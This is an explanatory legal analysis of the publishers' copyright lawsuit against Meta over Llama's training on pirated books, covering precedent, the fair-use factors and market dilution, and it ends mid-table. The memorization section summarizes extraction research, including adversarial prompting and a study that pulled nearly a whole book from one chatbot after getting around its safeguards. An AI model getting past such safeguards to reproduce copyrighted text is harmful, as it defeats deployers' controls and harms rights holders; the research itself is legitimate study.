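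The related cases remain separate, so the publishers keep their own complaint, evidence and lawyers and will get their own judgment. But Chhabria can coordinate the exchange of evidence so that Meta's employees do not have to answer the same questions in every case. For example, Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reports that a California judge has refused to excuse Zuckerberg from testifying under oath before trial in four AI copyright cases.

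### Which precedents now bind the court

After the transfer, the publishers can no longer rely on decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, as binding, though Chhabria may find them persuasive. Copyright is federal law, and the Ninth Circuit held in Newton v. Thomason (1994) that a court receiving a transferred case follows Ninth Circuit precedent on federal claims. When a judge transfers a case that depends on state law, the original state's law usually still applies.

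The publishers have lost the benefit of three decisions in particular. Texaco, the photocopying case, is the closest to Elsevier's business, and an Elsevier company was one of the plaintiffs. The Second Circuit counted the plaintiffs' lost licensing fees as market harm because companies could already buy photocopying licenses through a central clearinghouse. The publishers suing Meta want a court to treat AI training licenses the same way, but in Kadrey, Chhabria refused to count lost fees of that kind.

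The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning in Fox News v. TVEyes (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock and let its clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the viewing service was somewhat transformative but held that it was not fair use, largely because TVEyes was taking licensing revenue that belonged to Fox. The decision would have helped the publishers argue that even if training is transformative, that does not by itself make it fair use.

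Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024) might have been the most useful of the three. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned printed books and lent out the scans, in principle to one reader at a time for each printed copy. Hachette and three other publishers won, even though they supplied no sales data of their own to show harm. The Second Circuit reasoned that free digital copies would obviously compete with the publishers' e-books, and that the Internet Archive had the burden of showing otherwise. In Kadrey, by contrast, the authors lost largely because they lacked evidence.

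The comparison is limited because the Internet Archive gave readers whole books, which Llama does not normally do. Even a New York judge might therefore have demanded more evidence against Meta. The Ninth Circuit also puts the burden of proof on the defendant. In Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix (2020), it found that the publisher of a mash-up of Dr. Seuss and *Star Trek* had offered too little evidence about the market, and ruled against it.

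The move to California also meant that Meta gave up a precedent AI companies often cite. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the Second Circuit held that Google could scan millions of books without permission to build a search tool that showed short extracts. That decision would have bound a judge in Manhattan but is only persuasive in California. Meta can cite Ninth Circuit decisions there instead. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), for instance, the court found that a company could copy entire video games to learn how to make its own games compatible with Sega's console. Meta would describe training in similar terms, as copying whole works to extract unprotected information from them.

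Ninth Circuit precedent is less favorable to Meta on torrenting. In A&M Records v. Napster (2001), the court held that people who swapped songs over a file-sharing network were not making fair use of them. Meta can respond that Napster's users wanted to listen to the music, whereas it wanted training data. That response is more convincing for the files Meta downloaded than for any it uploaded, because the people who received the uploads may simply have wanted a free book.

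The change of circuit seems to help Meta. Texaco and Hachette would have put pressure on it over market harm, where the Kadrey authors were weakest. But the advantage is modest, because Supreme Court decisions apply in both circuits and neither appeals court has ruled on generative AI training. Any appeal by the publishers or Meta would now go to the Ninth Circuit, while an appeal in the OpenAI litigation in New York would go to the Second. If the two disagreed, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take up the issue.

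### A judge who has ruled on Llama before

The change of judge may matter more than the change of precedent. Chhabria has already found that training Llama was highly transformative, and Meta would otherwise have had to persuade a new judge of that. But he also told future plaintiffs what was missing from the Kadrey authors' case. Publishers Weekly titled its article on the ruling *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*.

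Judge Chhabria's remarks about market dilution were dicta, comments he did not need to make to decide the case (see the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models*, 2025). They don't bind any court, including his own, but he probably still has them in mind.

Chhabria has also refused some of what the authors' lawyers wanted in Kadrey. Almost three years into that suit, they asked to file a fifth version of the complaint, mainly to add a claim for contributory infringement. Chhabria called the request "quite difficult" to decide. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, he allowed the new claim but refused the authors' motion for evidence about the proposed class. The publishers have better-funded lawyers and a new complaint, so they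 start without that history.

### The schedule and the first trial

The publishers' case has no trial date. The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books will be Entrepreneur Media v. Meta, which Chhabria has set for May 3, 2027. Entrepreneur Media is suing only for itself, so the court does not have to decide whether to certify a class before trial.

PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that Chhabria will hear dispositive motions, which can end all or part of a case without a trial, on February 25, 2027. The final pretrial conference is on April 20. In October, he moved the trial from May 24 to May 3 because Meta's lead trial lawyer is due to represent Amazon in another trial in June. He added that if she still had a conflict and the other court would not postpone its trial, "this case is going to trial on May 3".

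If Meta settled with Entrepreneur Media, the next individual case would take that trial date, which makes it harder for Meta to avoid a trial by settling with one plaintiff at a time. Meta could still win the case on the February motions if Chhabria finds that the training and the torrenting were both lawful.

Those motions could give the publishers an early idea of their prospects. Entrepreneur Media alleges that Meta bypassed a licensing market and that Llama's output dilutes the market for its books and articles. Meta denies the dilution. If Entrepreneur Media offers evidence of dilution, Chhabria may have to rule on the kind of evidence he found lacking in Kadrey, probably well before the publishers' case reaches the same question.

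The result could also affect Meta directly. If Meta wins, the publishers can still contest every issue, because they are not parties to that case. If Meta loses, the doctrine of issue preclusion may let the publishers stop it from disputing a point it has already fought and lost. In Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), the Supreme Court gave trial judges broad discretion over when to allow this. Chhabria would be unlikely to apply it to market harm, which depends on the particular works, but he might apply it to a finding about how Meta used BitTorrent.

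## The argument that training is a transformative use

In Kadrey, Meta argued in detail that training Llama on the authors' books was fair use, and it will probably reuse much of that argument against the publishers. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed two months before Judge Chhabria ruled, gives its position on each of the four fair-use factors. The first three are the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied and the amount copied.

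### What Meta argued in Kadrey

Meta mainly argued that books and language models serve different purposes. People read books for pleasure or to learn, but they use Llama to edit an email, translate a paragraph or write computer code. Meta called Llama a tool "enabling anyone to create new, non-infringing text". It added that after nearly two years of litigation the authors had no evidence that anyone had ever used Llama as a substitute for reading their books.

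On the second fair-use factor, Meta said it had copied the books only to access information that copyright does not protect. It said training collects statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. The books may be creative, but Meta said it was not trying to exploit their creativity.

On the third factor, Meta argued that it had good reason to copy entire books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the evidence in its Kadrey ruling. About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but Meta's staff especially wanted books. One of the company's experts described books as "long but consistent". They help a model learn to work with more text at once, so it can handle a long prompt or use something from much earlier in a conversation.

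Meta also stressed that Llama does not let anyone read the authors' books. This matters to the first three fair-use factors. If users could read a novel through Llama, the model's purpose would look much more like the novel's, and it would be harder to believe that Meta had used only statistics.

Meta's brief also made a riskier point, that anyone may read and learn from a book without permission, even one found on a park bench. A group of law professors supporting the authors argued that if training resembles reading, Meta used the books for the same purpose as everyone else. Chhabria rejected that argument, partly because a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He also thought that a tool anyone can use could lead to far more new writing than teaching one person would.

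### The precedents behind the argument

The best-known precedent for copying on this scale is Authors Guild v. Google. Google scanned more than 20 million books and let the public search their full text. A search returned a few snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so nobody could piece a book together. The Second Circuit held that the search tool was highly transformative because it gave people information about books without giving them the books. Google had to copy each book in full, since a search of half a book would be unreliable.

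The decision helps Meta because it shows that a company can copy complete works for a sufficiently different purpose, and that how much the public can see may matter more than how much was copied.

In Google v. Oracle, Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform into Android, its phone operating system, so programmers could use commands they already knew. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the code but held that the copying was fair. It considered the use transformative because Google had created a new platform for programmers. Chhabria cited this reasoning when he described Llama as a tool with many uses.

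Meta relied heavily on the reverse-engineering cases, which bind Chhabria because they come from the Ninth Circuit. Besides Sega, the main one is Sony v. Connectix (2000). Connectix copied the PlayStation's built-in software to learn how it worked, then sold a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The court found fair use even though Connectix's product competed with the PlayStation. That helps Meta because Llama may compete with some books.

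Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that these cases share a principle. Sag (2026) filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in the OpenAI litigation in New York as an amicus, an outsider who advises the court, and supported neither side. In his view, copying that does not communicate an author's expression to a new audience does not replace the original, and is therefore fair use unless it causes significant market harm. One of his examples is A.V. v. iParadigms (2009), in which a company lawfully stored students' complete essays to check other essays for plagiarism.

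The Copyright Alliance takes the opposite view in its October brief in the same litigation. It argues that past fair-use cases can be instructive but do not dictate the result in later ones, even when the technology is similar. It also says the cases on book search, image search, Java code and reverse engineering are distinguishable from AI training.

Unlike Google's search tool and the plagiarism checker, Llama produces the same kind of material that Meta used to train it. Sag's principle still applies if the new text contains nobody else's expression, so it depends heavily on what Llama writes.

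### How the judges in Kadrey and Bartz reasoned

Chhabria wrote that there was "no serious question" that Meta's use was highly transformative. The authors made this easier to conclude by acknowledging that people use language models for things like business reports. Several testified that they had used one themselves, for example to find recipes or get tax advice. The authors also argued that Llama could imitate their styles, but copyright does not protect style.

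The judge decided the second fair-use factor for the authors and the third for Meta, but neither mattered much to the outcome. The second factor rarely decides a case, and it carries less weight once a work has been published. On the third, he doubted that copying less of each book would have made Llama less likely to produce a substitute for it, because Llama could not output a meaningful amount of the books.

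In Bartz, Judge Alsup decided each of these factors the same way for Anthropic's training copies. He compared Claude to a reader who wants to become a writer.

The two judges also treated memorization differently. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. This did not change his conclusion, because Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text. Chhabria relied instead on tests showing that Llama itself could reproduce very little.

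Meta would have trouble using Alsup's reasoning if the publishers proved that Llama had memorized their works. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can filter every answer. People can download Llama and run it themselves without Meta's filters. Meta trained Llama not to repeat certain text, and Chhabria found that this seemed to work, but people who download the model can modify it.

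### Warhol and the purpose of a general tool

The publishers' main reply on the first factor rests on Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court's most recent major fair-use decision. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol used her photograph to make a series of portraits. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to Condé Nast for the cover of a magazine about Prince. Warhol had given the image a new look and arguably a new meaning, but the Court held that this was not enough for the first factor to favor the foundation, because the photograph and the print both served as magazine portraits of Prince and the foundation had charged for the license.

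Under *Warhol*, if a new use is commercial and has the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. According to the law firm FKKS, Judge Bibas looked to this rule for guidance when he ruled against Ross. The Copyright Alliance argues that the decision has significantly undermined the older cases that AI companies cite.

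The *Warhol* majority discussed *Google v. Oracle* at length and treated it as consistent with its own approach. Judge Chhabria also applied *Warhol* throughout his analysis of the first fair-use factor and still decided that factor for Meta.

The harder problem is how broadly to describe Meta's purpose in copying the books. A judge could describe it narrowly as adjusting a model's parameters, which is not why people buy novels, or broadly as supplying people with useful and entertaining text, which is also what publishers do. *Warhol* does not specify exactly where between these two descriptions a judge should settle.

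In Ross, the Third Circuit described Ross's use fairly broadly. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the decision, that the court accepted that using headnotes to train a program was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers. But Westlaw and Ross both ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

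The same approach would not necessarily defeat Meta, because most of Llama's uses don't involve replacing books. The publishers would need to persuade Chhabria that writing substitutes for books is an important part of what Meta built Llama to do.

In a footnote in Kadrey, Judge Chhabria wrote that training a model designed to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, though probably still somewhat transformative. The publishers' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* describes Llama as capable of producing "novels, educational treatises, and scientific articles", which is different from being designed to produce them. Chhabria saw no sign in the Kadrey evidence that Meta had developed Llama to create books that would compete with the authors' books. Internal plans or marketing that promoted Llama as a replacement for textbooks would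 help the publishers much more than examples of what it can write.

The textbook publishers may have the best chance of defeating this argument. The Kadrey plaintiffs listed "a personal tutor" among the uses of language models, and Chhabria held that this purpose differed from that of their books, which were mostly novels, memoirs and plays. A tutor's purpose is much closer to that of a calculus textbook. A student who asks Llama to explain what a function is wants roughly the explanation that a Cengage textbook provides. Meta can answer that tutoring is only one of many uses, and that copyright does not give anyone a monopoly on explaining calculus.

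### Commercial use

Llama is a commercial project for Meta even though people can download it for free. Meta has estimated that generative AI will bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, and the publishers repeat this estimate in their complaint.

Chhabria criticized Meta for trying to dismiss its commercial motive. He considered the motive relevant to fair use overall and said it could matter a great deal if the copying harmed the market for the books. But a commercial motive counts for less when a use is highly transformative, so it did not change his view of the first factor. Sag goes further and calls the commercial nature of highly transformative uses "essentially irrelevant" in the OpenAI cases.

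Sag's position is hard to reconcile with *Warhol*, where the Court weighed the commercial nature of a use against how far its purpose differed from the original's. Under that approach, commerciality counts more heavily against fair use when the two purposes are closer. If Chhabria concluded that training Llama on textbooks was only modestly transformative, Meta's revenue forecasts could seriously hurt its defense.

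### Whether training uses an author's expression

Meta's comparison with Sega and Connectix depends on the rule that copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas. The companies in those cases copied protected code only because they had no other way to reach the unprotected functions inside it. Meta says it similarly copied books to reach unprotected patterns of language.

Chhabria didn't accept the comparison. He reasoned that word choice, word order and syntax are how people express their ideas, so statistics about them are "the product of creative expression". He also distinguished Authors Guild v. Google, because Google's search tool would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas training Llama requires well-written text. Meta's employees had said as much, and one wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

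Chhabria's finding that training depends on the books' creative expression is a significant loss for Meta's theory, though it had little effect on the result. Meta cannot easily argue to him now that training uses only facts. The finding is also in some tension with his conclusion that training has a very different purpose from the books. The two are compatible, because a person can use expression for a new purpose, as a parodist does. But a parodist needs the particular song being parodied, while Meta could have trained Llama without any particular novel.

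Sag dismisses as vague the objection that models "absorb" an author's expression. For him, the test is whether the expression reaches an audience. A reader would learn nothing about a novel's prose from a table of how often each word follows another, and Sag thinks a model that never repeats the novel is not very different from such a table.

Because the publishers' textbooks and journal articles are factual, Meta is in a slightly better position on the second factor than it was in Kadrey, but this probably won't matter much. Chhabria gave little weight to the factual nature of some of the works in Kadrey, and other defendants have won this factor but lost the case. In Texaco, the Second Circuit thought the factual nature of the journal articles favored the oil company, which still lost. The Third Circuit gave Ross a slight advantage for the same reason, according to Brinsa, and then ruled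 against it.

Factual works may even be worse for Meta overall. They help Meta slightly on the second factor, but people often read them to get answers, which Llama also provides, so Meta could lose more on the first factor than it gains on the second.

### Copying whole works

Chhabria accepted Meta's reason for copying entire books. Everyone agreed that models improve with more high-quality text, so training on a whole book improves Llama more than training on half of one. He also wrote that fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible. That reasoning could help Meta against the publishers' claim that it copied their works again for each new model.

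His reasoning has no obvious limit, however, because if more text always makes a better model, copying any amount is reasonable. The Third Circuit was stricter with Ross, which had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had not needed the headnotes, because it could have written its training questions from public court opinions. Brinsa quotes the court's conclusion: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

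Meta has a better reason than Ross did for not relying on public-domain material. Public-domain books are mostly old, and a model trained only on them would have little information about modern medicine or modern English. The publishers can reply that Meta could have paid for newer books, but that argument concerns licensing more than how much of each book Meta needed.

### The output tests in Kadrey

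Both sides in Kadrey hired experts to test how much of the authors' books Llama would repeat. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model reproduce its training text, a method called adversarial prompting, and no Llama model produced more than 50 tokens from any of the books. The authors' expert tested the model most prone to repetition and got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests. She agreed that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

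Fifty tokens is two or three sentences. For comparison, Chhabria noted that users of Google's search tool could see as much as 16% of a book in scattered snippets, and Google still won. The Second Circuit had warned that a continuous block of that size would raise a very different question.

These results are good evidence about the thirteen authors' books, but they say little about other books.

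### What later studies found

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, tested a much wider range of books on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Coauthor Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had represented Meta in Kadrey until January 2025.

The researchers took books from Books3 and divided them into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They did not have to generate the text thousands of times, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens gives the probability of the whole continuation:

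*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The extraction probability is the chance that the model produces all 50 correct tokens. It falls quickly if the model is even slightly unsure. If each correct token has a 90% chance, the model will produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. To produce them half the time, it needs an average of about 98.6% per token. A model that had never seen a passage would almost never get 50 tokens exactly right, so even an extraction probability of 1% is strong evidence of memorization.

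Even the largest models memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, had memorized a few famous books thoroughly. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the probability of extracting the text from the model was at least 50%. The figure for Llama 1 65B, an earlier model of similar size, was only about 4%. In a later version of the paper, the researchers reported that Llama 3.1 70B could produce nearly the whole novel when given only the opening words of the first chapter.

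By contrast, the figure for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey*, was 0.13%. The study and the court's evidence are therefore consistent. Llama had memorized very little of the typical plaintiff's book and a great deal of a few other books, probably because passages from famous books appear many times in the training data.

*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang, 2026) tested four commercial chatbot models from companies other than Meta. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96% of one book, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. All four models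 are now more than a year old.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty (2026) fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full prose. Given only plot descriptions, the models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books outside the fine-tuning data. The researchers did not test Llama, but the finding is relevant because anyone can download Llama and fine-tune it.

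### What ordinary users see

An extraction probability measures what a model can reproduce under unusual conditions. The tester normally needs a copy of the book to supply the exact words that come before each passage, and someone who already has the book has little reason to extract it. Most people ask Llama for help with a task, often through an app with extra safeguards, and will never see a page of *Harry Potter*. A figure of 42% does not mean that 42% of Llama's answers contain copied text, or that a user who asks for the book will get 42% of it.

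Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by its outputs "under realistic conditions". This is sensible for a chatbot that a company runs itself, but what counts as realistic is less clear for Llama, since software developers can download it, remove its safeguards and build it into their own products. The publishers could also argue that if a book can be recovered from the model, training stored expression as well as statistics, even if no user ever asks for the book.

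The publishers say that Llama produces several kinds of substitute for their works: near-verbatim copies, replacement textbook chapters, summaries, alternative versions of novels and imitations of particular authors. These differ a lot in legal significance, because a near-verbatim copy contains protected expression, while a summary may contain only facts and ideas, and an imitation of an author's style may contain nothing that copyright protects.

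The publishers' clearest example of copying is the calculus passage, a tiny part of a textbook that runs to more than 1,000 pages. A short extract can matter if it is the heart of a work. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), a magazine lost after quoting about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, including the part about pardoning Richard Nixon. Four standard examples of a function are not the heart of a calculus textbook. The publishers will need tests across many of their works that record the model, the prompts and the number of failed attempts.

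The publishers also cite Llama's output about its own training data, but this is weak evidence. A language model has no list of its training files and answers questions about them as it does any others, by producing likely text. Its output may name a textbook as training data because the book is famous, because the question suggested it, or because news articles about the lawsuits were in the training data. A denial would be equally unreliable. Meta's download records and training datasets are much better evidence. In Kadrey, they showed that the company had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

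## The dispute over harm to the market for books and articles

The fourth fair-use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the original, probably gives the publishers their best chance of beating Meta. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria treated it as the most important factor and said a company could lose on it even if its use was highly transformative. Courts ask what the defendant's copying has done to the market and what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. They count only harm from substitution, which occurs when people use the copy in place of the original. A harsh review can ruin a novel's sales without giving the novelist a claim, because the review doesn't replace the novel.

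In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that a model could write text that replaces a particular book, which he rejected on the evidence. The second was that copyright owners could lose the fees that AI companies would otherwise pay to train on their works, which he rejected as a matter of law. The third was that competing books written with the model could dilute the market, and this argument failed only because the authors had almost no proof. The publishers allege all three harms in their lawsuit.

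### Outputs that replace a particular work

In their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, the publishers call Llama "an infinite substitution machine". Besides the calculus passage, they describe what Llama wrote when someone asked it to summarize, imitate or continue their works. Asked to outline V.E. Schwab's fantasy novel *A Darker Shade of Magic* for a book club member with no time "to read or buy the book", Llama supplied the plot, the characters and some quotations. It also wrote a study guide to McGraw Hill's *The Art of Public Speaking* and an opening chapter imitating Sylvia Day's romance *One With You*, with the same narrator and the same husband. Its sequel to Turow's *Innocent* had ten chapters and ran to nearly 5,000 words.

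Chhabria's first category covers any text similar enough to a book to infringe its copyright, not just copied passages. Copyright can protect distinctive characters, and it gives owners the exclusive right to prepare derivative works such as sequels and abridgments. The *Innocent* sequel may therefore help the publishers more than the Schwab outline does, even if it repeats few of Turow's sentences.

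It is less clear that anyone would read the sequel instead of a Turow novel. The sequel is about 20 pages long, and in the excerpt that the publishers quote, the hero owes his acquittal to "his own lawyer, Tommy Molto", who is the prosecutor in Turow's books.

Llama made worse mistakes with Elsevier's articles. Its summary of a paper on quantum theories of consciousness was 20 times as long as the paper's abstract and credited the author with defending a theory that he had rejected. The publishers argue that most users would not notice, and that such errors damage the reputations of the author and the journal. That may be true, but damage to a reputation is not substitution, and the summary matters under the fourth factor only if people use it instead of the paper.

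Meta argued in Kadrey that nobody could use Llama to read the authors' books, and Judge Chhabria agreed, based on the output tests. The authors in Bartz did not allege infringing outputs, so neither Chhabria nor Judge Alsup has ruled on evidence like the examples in the publishers' complaint.

The publishers still need to show that ordinary users make such requests, and that some of those users would otherwise have bought the book. Records of what people ask Meta AI, the company's chatbot, could help with the first point, but they would not cover people who download Llama and run it on their own computers.

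### Lost license fees and the circularity argument

The publishers also allege that Meta took for free what other AI companies pay for. They point out that Meta itself bought licenses from four African-language book publishers in 2022 and later from Fox News, CNN and USA Today.

Meta's main response in Kadrey was that lost training fees do not count as harm, however large the market for them is. A company owes a license fee only if the law requires permission for the copying, and fair use requires no permission. A court that counts the missing fee against fair use therefore assumes that the copying was not fair use, which is the question it is supposed to decide. Any copyright owner could also claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use, so the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case.

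The Ninth Circuit accepted this reasoning for transformative uses in Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School (2020), a case about a school choir's use of songs. Chhabria followed Tresóna and held that the existence of a market for training licenses was irrelevant. Alsup reached the same conclusion in Bartz.

Chhabria predicts that AI companies will generally have to pay for books, even though he does not count the unpaid license fee itself as harm. In his view, a company needs a license if its copying does some other harm, such as dilution.

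The Association of American Publishers (2025), the industry's trade group, replied in a brief supporting the Kadrey authors that Meta's own reasoning was circular, because Meta called its use transformative and then treated that as a reason not to look at the market. The group relied on Texaco, in which the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees even though the market for them was new. To avoid circularity, the court counted only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under that test, it matters a great deal whether AI companies are buying licenses.

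To show that they are, the association listed 66 deals as of April 2025 and cited an estimate that the market for training licenses was worth $2.5 billion and could reach $30 billion within a decade. The list helps book publishers less than its length suggests, because most of the deals are with news organizations and magazines. Only seven involve book or journal publishers: five with Wiley, one with Taylor & Francis and one with HarperCollins. None of the five publishers suing Meta is on the list. Some of the deals may also cover uses other than training. ProRata, an AI company with 17 of the 66 deals, shares revenue with publishers according to how much its answers draw on their content.

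Meta distinguished Texaco by arguing that the oil company's scientists photocopied articles to read them, which is what the articles were for. That is a good answer in the Ninth Circuit, but it makes the licensing question depend on the first factor. If Chhabria decided that training Llama on textbooks was barely transformative, the rule from Tresóna might not apply, and the publishers could ask him to count their lost licensing fees. That argument is more likely to succeed than asking him to abandon his view of the law.

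The US Copyright Office disagreed with both judges in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, which it released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office thought unlicensed training should weigh against fair use where developers can obtain licenses, but that the market-harm factor may favor developers where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. The report does not bind any court.

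If lost fees did count, Meta would argue that a workable market cannot form. It said in Kadrey that one book adds almost nothing to a model, and that authors usually keep the right to license their books for training. A developer would therefore have to negotiate hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate deals for works of very little individual value. Meta also argued that a company may pay for convenient access to well-organized data even when it doesn't need a copyright license, so the existing deals are weaker evidence of a market for such licenses than they seem.

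Chhabria found it hard to believe that no market would develop. He expected publishers to acquire the necessary rights from their authors and license many books at once. Meta's argument is probably even weaker for scientific journals, because a large journal publisher often controls the rights to many thousands of articles and can license them together.

The publishers also claim they lost ordinary sales, since Meta could have bought the books it downloaded. In Kadrey, Meta responded to the same claim by saying it could have bought used copies or scanned library books without paying the authors anything. Chhabria thought the loss of isolated sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use.

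Alsup took the lost sales more seriously in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. He quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had said that letting people take any textbook they wanted for research "would destroy the academic publishing market". Cengage and McGraw Hill will presumably quote the lawyer's statement too.

### Meta's abandoned licensing talks

The publishers allege that Meta came close to paying for books. Between January and April 2023, its employees discussed raising the budget for licensing datasets from $17 million to as much as $200 million. In early April, after someone referred the question to Zuckerberg, Meta's business development team received verbal instructions to stop. The publishers quote an employee who explained that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy."

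Meta gave a different account in Kadrey, saying that the talks had failed because some publishers lacked the necessary rights, some had too few titles to be useful, and some wanted unrealistic sums. Chhabria noted that only one publisher had given Meta a price and that some had apparently ignored its messages. But he also wrote that Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers.

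The budget is decent evidence that Meta thought books were worth paying for, which undercuts its claim that no market could form. It is much weaker evidence of what a license would have cost. If Meta had spread $200 million across the roughly two million publications it allegedly torrented from LibGen in 2022, it would have paid about $100 for each, but it may have planned to spend the money on fewer works or on data other than books.

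The employee's remark is more awkward for Meta, because it suggests that the company avoided licenses partly to protect its legal position. A jury might also see it as a sign that Meta knew it was taking a risk, which could affect damages. But the remark does not show that Meta needed a license. A company that sincerely believed in its fair-use defense might also worry that paying for one book would make the defense look weaker. In Campbell, the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody a song and been refused. The Supreme Court did not hold this against them, saying the request might have been a good-faith attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

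As long as Chhabria considers lost training fees irrelevant, the abandoned talks have little bearing on the fourth factor in any case.

### The two judges' disagreement over market dilution

If a reader buys a romance novel written with AI instead of one by a human, the human author loses a sale just as if the reader had found a pirated copy. Chhabria called this indirect substitution. He expected it to hurt little-known writers most. He wrote that AI-written mysteries might barely affect sales of Agatha Christie's books, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

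Meta argued in Kadrey that courts should consider only infringing outputs, and that competition from new, non-infringing works is legitimate. It again cited Sega and Connectix, but Chhabria distinguished them because Llama, unlike the products in those cases, gets part of its ability to compete from the creative expression in the copied works. He also rejected the argument that dilution should not count because it had never decided a fair-use case. He reasoned that the issue had not really come up because no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works so quickly.

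Alsup had taken Meta's side of this argument two days earlier. According to Fortune's *AI training is fair use federal judge rules Anthropic copyright case* (2025), he accepted that Claude could increase competition for the authors' works, but said that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books.

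Chhabria called the analogy inapt because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little effort. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* makes the same objection and calls the comparison "absurd".

Alsup's conclusion is easier to defend than his analogy. Copyright has never protected romance novelists from competition with each other, and if an AI-written romance contains none of a novelist's expression, it is not obvious why she should have a claim over it. But Chhabria's view arguably fits the wording of section 107 better. The statute refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is the copying. If copying her novels enabled Llama to produce romances that people read instead of hers, her lost sales are an effect of the copying.

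The Copyright Office supported this broader reading, though it admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory". In a passage the publishers quote, it warned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training.

When weighing the public benefits of Meta's copying, Chhabria mainly considered those connected with creating new expression. Llama's usefulness for filling in tax forms therefore did little to help Meta's defense, while its usefulness for writing helped slightly.

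### Why the Kadrey authors lost on market harm

The Kadrey authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. They relied on the other two theories, which Chhabria called "clear losers".

Meta's expert, Michael Sinkinson, testified that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books or of other books in Llama's training data. The authors replied mainly that this was irrelevant. One of their experts had briefly discussed articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon, but he admitted when questioned that he did not know of any book written with a Meta model.

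Sinkinson's evidence was limited. It covered only a short period after the release, and readers could already use ChatGPT and other models to write books, so one more model might have made little difference. Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively ruled out future harm, but the authors answered Meta's evidence only with speculation.

The Kadrey plaintiffs also asked Judge Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in Hachette v. Internet Archive. He refused because the chain of inferences was too long. In Hachette, the court only had to suppose that some readers would take a free copy of a book instead of paying for it. In Kadrey, he would have had to suppose that people would use Llama in particular to write books, that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing those books, and that readers would buy them instead of the plaintiffs'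 books.

The next plaintiffs do not face an especially high standard. Chhabria wrote that he would have had to send the fourth factor to a jury if the authors had offered any evidence of dilution on which it could find for them.

### How the publishers' complaint responds

The publishers' lawyers evidently drew on that ruling. They quote Chhabria's description of a technology that can generate "literally millions of secondary works" and apply it to Llama. The new complaint also addresses each of the four questions that he said the Kadrey plaintiffs left unanswered.

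| Chhabria's question | What the publishers allege | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
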